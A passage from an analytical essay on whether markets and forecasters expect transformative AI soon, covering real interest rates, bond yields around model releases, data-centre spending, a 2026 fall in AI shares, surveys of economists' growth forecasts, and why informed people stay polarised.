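At the end of 2022, the actual rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could make a fortune by betting against government bonds. The far camp has used the argument too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats interest rates and asset prices as investors' forecast that AGI isn't coming soon.

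### Rates have risen, mostly for other reasons

The best measure of the real rate comes from bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) reports that the 30-year rate on these bonds reached 3.05 percent in mid-July 2026, the highest since the US Treasury reintroduced them in 2010. The record, 4.40 percent, dates from between 1998 and 2001, when the market was small. TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the rate was 2.973 percent at an auction on 20 August. In September the rate on ordinary 10-year bonds reached 5.04 percent, its highest since July 2007, and *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase since late February came from real rates.

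The 30-year real rate has therefore risen by about 1.4 points since the end of 2022. The model would imply roughly a one in four chance of transformative AI by 2043 if AI had caused the whole rise, but AI clearly didn't. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) finds big jumps in real rates after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the war between the US and Iran. Global Times' *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) lists as causes oil prices, the war, government spending and the Federal Reserve's expected rate rises. Phillips's *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (2026) adds strong economic data.

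AI may have caused part of the rise in interest rates even if lenders don't expect AGI, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which pushes rates up. Someone who took Chow and colleagues' advice at the end of 2022 and bet against long-term bonds has probably made money, mainly because of a war and inflation.

Halperin still thinks the argument holds. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he says that interest rates are nowhere near what they would be if markets believed "what the people in San Francisco believe". He doesn't claim that rates can show much about milder outcomes. Growth of 5 percent a year would be astounding by American standards but still hard to detect in rates.

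### How good is the interest-rate argument?

Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023 that explosive growth would raise real interest rates under every mainstream economic model, but that claim now has a counterexample. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The model includes different kinds of household. If AI makes the owners of risky assets rich while others fear for their wages, the worried households may want more safe bonds, which would push rates down. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality but thought it would only dampen the rise in rates, since the newly rich would own most of the wealth and have little reason to save.

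Uncertainty can have a similar effect, because people save more when they can't tell what is coming. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), long-term growth averages about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI led to a treatment that added thirty healthy years to people's lives, many would save more to afford it.

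The most direct evidence comes from Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026). It compares changes in US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 with changes on other dates, and uses the forecasting site Metaculus to sort the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress. Oddly, long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the releases classed as good news.

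The simplest model implies that each release made investors expect slightly less growth, or a slightly lower chance of either extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's, and don't choose between them. Another is that wealthy people save much of what they gain from AI and put it into safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour a third, that an AI boom would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

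A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This suggests that investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how good it is. But these effects can't explain the overall movement of yields. Thirty lasting falls of a tenth of a percentage point would have lowered yields by three points, and yields rose over the same years.

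Other critics doubt that bond traders think about AGI at all. A commenter on the 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* guessed that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no estimate of the probability of transformative AI. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* quotes another critic, who wrote that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent. Traders would also gain little from winning a bet that pays off only when everyone is either dead or extremely rich.

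The last point is weaker than it looks, because a trader can profit once other traders start expecting AGI, even if it hasn't arrived. Chow and colleagues estimate that a rise of 3 percentage points in real rates would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60 percent, so traders who expected such a rise would have good reason to act early. But if no traders had thought about AGI, the low rates of 2022 reflected inattention and were not evidence about AGI.

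Interest rates depend on how much people expect to consume, while the debate is usually about when AGI will arrive. If a company built AI as able as top humans in 2028 and the economy took thirty years to make full use of it, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, real rates would probably not move much. Low rates are therefore better evidence against an economic explosion than against AGI. Given Maresca's model and the bond data, they are only moderate evidence even against an explosion.

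### Data centres as conviction or as a bubble

The companies that build data centres do think about AI, and they are spending extraordinary sums. Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
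| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate because some of the money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter infer what the companies expect from how much they spend, since these companies know the technology and risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow. They conclude that the companies must expect AI to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, which would add about 5 percentage points to GDP in total by 2030. The paper's larger scenarios, with up to 58 points, add further booms described in industry forecasts.

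Five points would be several times what more cautious economists predict, but it wouldn't require AGI. So the spending doesn't show that these companies are betting on AGI, even if they have judged their investments correctly. The method also can't detect a bubble, because it assumes that the investments will at least break even.

In late 2025, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. Some members thought companies were building so much because of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring in far more revenue.

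The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". "Circular" means that companies invest in their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has bought anything. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI, which trains its models on Nvidia's chips, partly fits this pattern.

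The Bank of England is worried about the scale of AI financing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the biggest data-centre owners will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before. Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Much of the borrowing goes through separate legal entities that rely on the big companies' leases and guarantees, so outsiders can't easily tell who would lose money if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

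Circular deals can make demand look bigger than it is, but they can't account for all of it, because millions of people and businesses pay for Claude and ChatGPT with their own money. It is unclear whether they will pay enough to justify the investment. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined $105 billion is about a seventh of what the five big companies are forecast to spend this year. The gap overstates any loss, since buildings and chips last for several years and the five also earn money from AI in other ways, but revenue still has to keep growing quickly.

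An AI bubble would be weak evidence about how near AGI is. In the late 1990s investors were right that the internet would matter and still lost heavily on internet shares. Halperin considers it entirely plausible that AI will bring another boom like that one, with fast growth for AI companies and no transformation of the economy within five years. Conversely, if several companies built AGI at about the same time and competed on price, their customers could get most of the benefit while lenders went unpaid.

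### The fall in AI shares

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent in a day to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week, though Morningstar reports that prices then partly rebounded.

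If share prices tracked the expected date of AGI, their fall would mean that investors were pushing that date back while forecasters were bringing it forward. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in November, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same week that shares lost the $4 trillion.

The explanations that people gave at the time were mostly about other things:

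- Financing. Reuters reported worries about how companies would pay for their data centres and whether the spending would bring adequate returns. The Bank of England added that some hedge funds had made the fall worse by selling to reduce their own debts.
- Politics. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.
- Interest rates. A profit of $100 in ten years' time is worth $61 today at a rate of 5 percent and $56 at 6 percent. A one-point rise in rates therefore takes 9 percent off its value, even if everyone's expectations of AI stay the same.

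Competition can also lower one AI company's share price when a rival does well. Peers thought Anthropic's rapid growth suggested that OpenAI was overvalued, but that is no reason to think AI as a whole is progressing more slowly.

Chow and colleagues go further, arguing that good news about AGI could lower share prices. If people began to expect explosive growth, real interest rates would jump, which would make distant profits worth less today. There is no sign that this happened in November, but the possibility is another reason not to treat share prices as a measure of how close AGI is.

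The fall should still slightly lower anyone's estimate that AGI is near, since some investors may have sold because they had come to doubt the technology. Suppose that a fall this large had a 25 percent chance of happening this autumn if AGI is far and a 20 percent chance if it is near. These numbers are invented, but a much bigger difference is hard to defend because AI shares had been so expensive and volatile. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, so a person who was 50 percent confident that AGI is near should drop to 44 percent. They should also have become a little more confident when the same shares reached their record in October.

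The fall could matter more for its effect on when AGI arrives than as evidence about it. AI companies need money to train larger models, and OpenAI was expecting heavy losses. If lenders and shareholders stopped funding them, computing power would grow more slowly and AGI would probably come later. The funding hasn't stopped so far. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027, and whether they get it will be a better test than Nvidia's share price.

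### Which prices are about AGI?

Revenue, capital spending and share prices mostly track profits from products that exist or that companies expect to sell within a few years. Revenue is the most reliable of the three because customers are paying for something they can use now. It would become evidence about AGI if it kept tripling after the market for coding agents was saturated, because the growth would have to come from AI doing many other kinds of work.

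Long-term real interest rates are the only common measure that depends directly on whether people expect explosive economic growth or a catastrophe. They also depend on wars, deficits and central banks, so a change of one or two percentage points shows very little about those expectations, though a rise of six points with no war or inflation to explain it would be hard to dismiss.

Chow and colleagues would like investors to be able to trade more specific assets, such as bonds whose payments depend on GDP decades from now. The price of a contract that pays out if the US economy grows by more than 10 percent in any year before 2040 would show fairly directly what people with money at stake think of the *AI 2027* team's forecast. The contract still wouldn't pay out for an AGI that existed in a laboratory but had not yet changed the economy.

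## Is the disagreement about how fast AI improves or about what capable AI would do?

Investors who bet against rapid growth may doubt that AI will become very capable, or they may expect it to but doubt that this would change the economy much. Economists' growth forecasts are ambiguous in the same way, and two attempts to resolve this have reached opposite conclusions.

### Economists and insiders

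*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, formerly of OpenAI, collects predictions of how much AI will add to economic growth. Most economists expected 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year, while most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

Two of the papers on his list show what he means. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, assumes that AI could help with 20 percent of the tasks Americans do at work, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years:

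20% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks

With so little automation, productivity rises by at most 0.71 percent over the whole decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assume that AI can do every task within twenty years, and in their model growth reaches about 18 percent a year. The annual rates differ by a factor of about 250. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a factor of 25 because it compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. The papers don't contradict each other, because their estimates are based on very different assumptions about what AI can do.

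Other entries fit Cunningham's conclusion less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his result, without assuming anything like AGI. The highest figure, 30 points, comes from an Epoch AI model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't personally expect such growth in the US over the next ten years.

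### Asking the same people both questions

Cunningham also wrote in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (October 2025) that the field needed more forecasts of AI's economic impacts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected such forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

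Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and then forecast the economy under each. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, a single AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film contract, and robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world. An ability counts only if the AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional.

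On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for annual growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. For 2045 to 2049, they expected only 3.5 percent growth if progress by 2030 had been rapid.

Karger and colleagues then used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts among its sources. Suppose Anna and Ben are forecasting growth. Both are certain that slow progress would mean 1 percent growth. Under rapid progress, Anna's best guess is 6 percent and Ben's is 2 percent, and each thinks growth is equally likely to turn out 3 percentage points above or 3 points below their own guess. Anna gives rapid progress a 75 percent chance and Ben gives it 25 percent, for an average of 50 percent.

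Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It comes from four sources here:

1. Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Under rapid progress, growth ends up 3 points from the person's guess, and 3² is 9. Under slow progress, they have no uncertainty. The average is 4.5.
2. Disagreement about growth within a scenario. Under rapid progress, Anna's guess gets three times the weight of Ben's, because she thinks the scenario three times as likely. The weighted mean is 5 percent, which is 1 point from her guess and 3 points from his. The weighted average of 1² and 3² is 3. They agree about slow progress, so averaging over the two scenarios gives 1.5.
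3. Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The scenarios' means, 5 and 1 percent, are 4 points apart. For both Anna and Ben, this contributes 0.75 × 0.25 × 4² = 3.
4. Disagreement about which scenario will happen. With the means of 5 and 1 percent, Anna's probabilities imply growth of 4 percent and Ben's imply 2 percent. Each is 1 point from the overall mean of 3, so this contributes 1.

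The total is 10, which makes the shares easy to compare with the survey's results for economists:

| Source of the spread | Anna and Ben | Economists, growth 2025–29 | Economists, growth 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 45% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 15% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 30% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 10% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

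Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. Where they do disagree, their disagreement about growth within a given scenario is more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about the pace of AI. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do.

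The method doesn't guarantee this result. In the paper's worked example, two imaginary forecasters expect very fast growth under rapid progress, and 89 percent of the spread is between scenarios.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders, while the table compares economists with one another. Pooling the survey's economists and AI experts hardly changes the table's result, so this difference probably doesn't explain the opposite answers. For growth in the late 2040s, disagreement within a scenario makes up 26.3 percent of the pooled spread, and disagreement about the scenario still makes up 0.3 percent.

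The gap between the two groups' medians also seems to be mostly about effects. For the late 2040s, AI experts expected 3.0 percent growth overall and economists 2.5. The AI experts' median probability of rapid progress was 15 percent, against the economists' 10, and they expected 5.3 percent growth in that scenario instead of 3.5. Giving economists the AI experts' probability would add roughly

5% × (3.5 − 2.5) = 0.05 points

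to their overall forecast, while giving them the AI experts' view of the effects would add

10% × (5.3 − 3.5) = 0.18 points

These sums are rough, since medians don't combine neatly, but they agree with Karger and colleagues.

The bigger difference is who took part. Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, and the 30 who finished the survey were not much like the insiders Cunningham had in mind. A 15 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 is far below what the *AI 2027* team's latest forecasts imply. A survey with many people like that team would have found much more disagreement about pace. So Cunningham and Karger and colleagues can both be right, because Cunningham compares economists with the most bullish insiders, while Karger and colleagues compare them with more typical AI experts.

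### What the "rapid" scenario can hide

The survey may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Forecasters chose whichever of three scenarios fitted best, so "rapid" covers everything from AI slightly closer to that description than to "moderate" up to strong AGI. If one forecaster expects 4 percent growth from AI at the weak end of that range and another expects 30 percent from strong AGI, the decomposition counts their difference as disagreement about economic effects, although they are imagining different technology.

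Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because people's written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in similar ways. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. If robots lag behind, physical work can slow the rest of the economy, so a modest growth forecast that assumes slow progress in robotics is partly a forecast about AI progress.

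The mismatched dates cause more trouble. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. Much of that growth would come before the AI in the scenario existed, so the choice of scenario could hardly make a large difference. The later forecast covers 2045 to 2049, long after the date the scenarios describe. Two economists might agree about AI in 2030, while one expects strong AGI in 2035 and the other in 2070. Their growth forecasts would differ because of AI progress, but the decomposition would count this as a disagreement within a scenario.

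The analysis also treats forecasts of growth above 10 percent as 10 percent so that a few extreme forecasts don't dominate the results. This is sensible for studying typical economists, but it removes most of the difference between someone who expects 12 percent growth and someone who expects 30.

These problems weaken the comparison between pace and effects, but they don't account for the economists' median forecast of 3.5 percent. The description of rapid progress is demanding, and many economists who read it still expected growth only a little faster than usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their reasons, including slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that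 would outweigh these obstacles.

### Would AGI make growth explode?

Cunningham replied in April in a draft, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026). He finds the rapid scenario close to his own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. He is puzzled that experts expect so little from it, and unsure how much of the difference comes from different definitions of AGI.

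His own argument uses a standard formula for economic output:

output = technology × capital<sup>1/3</sup> × labour<sup>2/3</sup>

Cunningham imagines 100 million AGIs in the United States, about one for each leading AI chip he expects the world to have in 2030, with the number doubling every year. Once AGIs greatly outnumber human workers, the total supply of labour also doubles every year, which multiplies output by 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 1.59. In his draft, Cunningham says that output would grow by a third, so he seems to have understated his case. Growth would be slower in the first year, when going from 100 million to 200 million AGIs, alongside about 167 million people in the labour force, would raise output by 24 percent. These estimates exclude the effects of any extra investment or better technology.

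People adopt new technology slowly, but Cunningham argues that this would only delay the explosion by a few years. Cunningham supposes that the economy takes twenty years to close half of the gap between its actual and potential output, or about 3.5 percent of the gap each year. If potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times its starting level. The gap is then 31 times the original economy, and closing 3.5 percent of it adds more than the whole original economy.

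This answer depends on adoption speeding up as the possible gains grow. If a hospital can reorganise only a limited number of departments a year, it will not reorganise thirty times as many because the technology is thirty times as good. Cunningham would reply that such large gains would give people enormous incentives to get round whatever was slowing them down. That is plausible for a software company but less so for a clinical trial, because patients' bodies take time to respond however much money is at stake.

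He also rejects the idea that human work will remain a bottleneck after AGI, because AI that can't do that work isn't AGI by his definition. Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, reaches a similar result by dividing work into "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, and "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without (live theatre might be an example). Once computers can do all the valuable work, the economy automates every bottleneck, and growth depends on how fast computing power expands.

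Narayanan and Kapoor don't have to deny any of this, as their joint essay with the *AI 2027* team shows. They object to the idea that an AI company could reach that point through research alone.

### Bottlenecks inside and outside AI

How fast AI improves can't be fully separated from what capable AI does, because AI research is part of the economy. If AI speeds up AI research, that is an economic effect, and it also determines how capable the next AI will be. AI Frontiers traces the gap between growth forecasts to disputes over hard tasks, institutional friction and whether AI can automate innovation. Whether AI can diagnose a cough is a question about AI, whether hospitals will let it is a question about institutions, and whether it can automate innovation is a question about both.

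*AI 2027* predicts that recursive self-improvement will remove one bottleneck after another. If experiments need too much computing power, automated researchers can design experiments that need less. If models learn too slowly on the job, automated researchers can invent a better way of learning. On this view, today's weaknesses are mostly research problems, and there will soon be vastly more researchers to work on them.

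Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. A company may have to let AI handle real customers before anyone discovers which mistakes it makes, and a regulator has to decide how many mistakes to accept. A million brilliant AI researchers couldn't collect experience in one year if it comes from events that take ten years to happen.

A simple formula shows why the remaining bottlenecks matter so much. If AI reduces a share s of the time a process takes to nothing, the process becomes faster by a factor of

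1 / (1 − s)

Suppose developing a drug takes four years in the laboratory and six years of trials and approval. AI that did all the laboratory work instantly would save 40 percent of the time, making the process about 1.7 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to shorten the trials and approval too.

The near camp can reply that AI might choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail and each year of trials produces more treatments. That is a good reply about medicine, but the first part of the argument in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on it. A company needs no regulator's approval to test most ideas for training a model, and it can run many tests at once. AI research may therefore have fewer outside bottlenecks than almost any other field. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the resulting AI could do everything else.

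### Two colleagues with the same data

A disagreement between two colleagues is useful here because it rules out many other explanations, such as different information or professions. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, recorded a discussion of their forecasts. Erdil's were the most conservative at Epoch, and Barnett's were among the most aggressive. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15.

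They agreed about much of the economics. Both were unconvinced by Dario Amodei's picture of AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, because brilliant researchers do only a small share of the world's paid work. They expected AI to have its main effect by doing ordinary jobs.

Barnett separated AI's capability from its effects unusually clearly. He expected that in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner, AI would be capable enough to produce 30 percent growth. But even if AI matched humans at everything and was cheap to run, he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that growth would reach that rate. His median date for 30 percent growth was therefore later, about 20 years away or slightly more.

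Erdil thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, and he expected 5 percent growth only about five years after that. The two men's milestones aren't quite the same, but most of the gap between their forecasts seems to come from disagreement about when AI will be capable enough, which fits Cunningham's explanation. They may also disagree about its effects. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour.

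Erdil was cautious mainly because AI had improved much faster at mathematics than at what he called agency, the ability to carry out a plan, notice when it has gone wrong and adapt. Most jobs need agency, but few need advanced mathematics. He also argued that agency would be harder for AI, using chess as a comparison. Computers needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Such a wide range among people suggests that evolution never made humans good at chess. People differ much less at everyday skills, which suggests that evolution has already refined those skills and that they will be hard for machines to match.

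Barnett mostly accepted this argument. He added that people overrate rare abilities, such as proving theorems, and overlook ones that nearly everyone has, such as assembling furniture. He had also watched an AI agent get stuck in loops on ordinary web pages. His and Erdil's timelines still differed by a factor of two or three, partly because they had started far apart. Before studying AI, Erdil might have put 30 percent growth about 200 years away, while Barnett had expected it late this century.

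If Erdil was right about which abilities matter, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should change growth forecasts less than a modest improvement in agency would. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) gives this view some support by attributing much of the uncertainty about AI's economic impact to benchmarks that don't match the tasks people do at work.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

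The strongest 2026 evidence for recursive self-improvement is the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI that Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures for Anthropic. In the formula above, that corresponds to AI doing 41 percent of the research process instantly:

1 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7

In practice AI presumably makes many parts of the process somewhat faster, but the formula helps explain how the two camps can interpret the same number so differently. The speed-up is 2.5-fold at 60 percent, fivefold at 80 percent and tenfold at 90 percent. Someone who expects AI to keep taking over research at a steady rate should therefore expect progress to accelerate sharply. *AI 2027* interprets the estimate this way.

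Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can reply that the largest gains come from automating the last parts, which may be the hardest. These could include judging which experiments are worth running, waiting for large training runs to finish and finding out how models fail in real use. A 1.7-fold speed-up doesn't refute either side's view, since both expected partial automation to help somewhat. But it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well than a 1.1-fold speed-up would have, and it is the kind of result they want an early warning system to detect.

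The estimate could also be wrong. It depends heavily on the judgment of METR's staff, who were very uncertain, and METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed. The randomised pilot with Claude Fable 5 is cleaner evidence, but it covered only one research task.

Faster research inside a lab also doesn't show that bottlenecks outside it are disappearing. To show that, the research would have to produce AI that learns a job with much less real-world experience. So far, the clearest gains have been on tasks with checkable answers, not in learning on the job. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than it fits *AI 2027*. But the 1.7-fold speed-up, if real, is recent, and its effect on the next models may not have shown up yet.

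## Why do people who share evidence and talk it over still disagree?

The two camps have had many chances to learn from each other. Daniel Kokotajlo has debated both Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Eli Lifland has debated Kapoor. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor counted eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year. They found that talking made it much easier for the two camps to understand each other, but the main disagreement remained. Under certain assumptions, conversations like these should end in agreement.

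### When rational people have to agree

The mathematician Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must reach the same conclusion if they meet two conditions:

- They have common priors, meaning that they would believe the same things if they had the same information.
- Their conclusions are common knowledge. Each knows what the other thinks, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

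Suppose Maya and Leo have a jar that is equally likely to contain two-thirds red balls or two-thirds blue balls. Each secretly draws a ball and puts it back. Maya's is red, so she thinks there is a 67 percent chance that the jar is mostly red. Leo's is blue, so he thinks the chance is 33 percent. They tell each other these percentages and nothing else. Each can then work out which colour the other saw. One red ball and one blue ball cancel out, so both settle on 50 percent.

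Maya only had to give her opinion, not describe her evidence. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". It is a good summary only if that person reasons well and speaks honestly. If Leo thought Maya was bad at arithmetic, he would learn much less from her estimate of 67 percent.

The two camps in the AGI debate still disagree mainly because they lack common priors. A prior includes both a person's starting probability that AGI is near and the evidence they expect to see if it is near or if it is far. Two people can therefore both start at 50 percent and still have different priors, which makes the difference easy to miss. Common knowledge is a smaller problem because both camps publish their conclusions and discuss them face to face, even though nobody can check an endless series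 of "I know that you know".

### How one observation can push people apart

Suppose Maya and Leo both think there is a 50 percent chance that AGI is near. Then AI gets perfect scores on important tests while productivity across the economy stays flat. The scores impress Maya, and the flat productivity doesn't surprise her because she expects businesses to take years to benefit from even very capable AI. She thinks this combination is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is far. This likelihood ratio of 2 changes her odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises her probability that AGI is near to 67 percent.

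Leo thinks that if AGI were near, AI would already be doing a noticeable share of the world's work. He considers the combination half as likely if AGI is near as if it is far, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. He therefore moves from even odds that AGI is near to odds of one to two, or 33 percent.

The neighbours who saw an empty driveway also drew different conclusions, but both became more confident that the family was away, whereas Maya and Leo moved in opposite directions. Psychologists call it belief polarisation when people who already disagree move further apart like this, and many have treated it as plainly irrational.

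Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when people can reasonably move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. If two people agree on how likely an observation is under each hypothesis, it must move them in the same direction, however far apart they started. They can move in opposite directions if something else also affects what they see and they have different beliefs about it. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White, while Bob thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

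For Maya and Leo, the other factor is how quickly businesses benefit from capable AI. Suppose they agree on these invented chances of seeing perfect scores and flat productivity together:

| | Businesses benefit slowly | Businesses benefit quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 50% | 0% |
| AGI is far | 20% | 20% |

Maya is 80 percent sure that businesses benefit slowly, and Leo is only 20 percent sure. Both think this speed has nothing to do with whether AGI is near. If AGI is near, the chance of the observation is

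Maya: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%

Leo: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0% = 10%

Maya and Leo both give the evidence a 20 percent probability if AGI is far. That gives Maya a likelihood ratio of 2 and Leo one of 0.5, although they agree on every number in the table.

Maya also becomes 93 percent sure that businesses benefit slowly, and Leo goes from 20 to 47 percent. They now disagree more about AGI but less about their crux.

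Exchanging percentages won't help them as it did with the jar, because neither has seen anything the other hasn't. Evidence about how quickly businesses benefit would help.

People can also disagree because they trust a source to different degrees. CAS LMU's *Polarization and disagreement*, a blog post from a research centre in Munich, explains that small differences in trust can grow into large disagreements without anyone being biased. Jern and colleagues apply a similar idea to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies. One study suggested that the death penalty deters crime, and the other suggested that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident of what they already thought.

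Besides bias, a possible explanation for this is that the participants assumed that researchers tend to find what they expect and that most researchers disagreed with them. A study that supported their view would then be impressive, because the researchers had probably expected the opposite, while a study against it would be no surprise. Similarly, someone who thinks AI evaluators are mostly enthusiasts will discount a high score, and someone who thinks academics are determined to find fault will discount a critical paper.

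### When it isn't reasonable

Jern and colleagues show only that polarisation can have an innocent explanation. The philosopher Thomas Kelly pointed out in 2008 that people often examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and so find more problems with it. Those problems may be real, but someone who looks for flaws only in the benchmarks that worry them has probably missed similar flaws in the surveys that reassure them. It would be unreasonable for them to treat the surveys as sound because they have found no flaws.

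Another warning sign is being able to predict which way new evidence will move you. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, explains that under the standard rules of probability, your present belief must equal your best estimate of your future belief. Maya should have thought there was a 30 percent chance of seeing perfect scores with flat productivity. That would take her to 67 percent, and not seeing it would take her to 43 percent. The average is where she started:

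0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 43% ≈ 50%

If one result would make a person more confident in a view, the opposite result has to make them less confident. Anyone who can tell in advance that the next survey will strengthen their view, whatever it finds, is breaking this rule. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that both sides of the AGI debate grow more certain as data on AI adoption come in.

Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that different background beliefs can explain why Maya and Leo moved apart once, but not why either should have expected to move in a particular direction. But he also thinks the standard rule against such expectations is too strict, and that predictable polarisation can be rational. Even so, it seems wise for people who expect every result to confirm their view to check whether they are being fair to the evidence.

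### Two worldviews

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader explanation is that the two camps hold different worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary, standards of evidence, predictions and possibly values. These parts support one another, so it is hard to change one and keep the rest. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute has what they call the unusual goal of stating a worldview instead of defending a single claim, and it doesn't answer the other side's arguments point by point.

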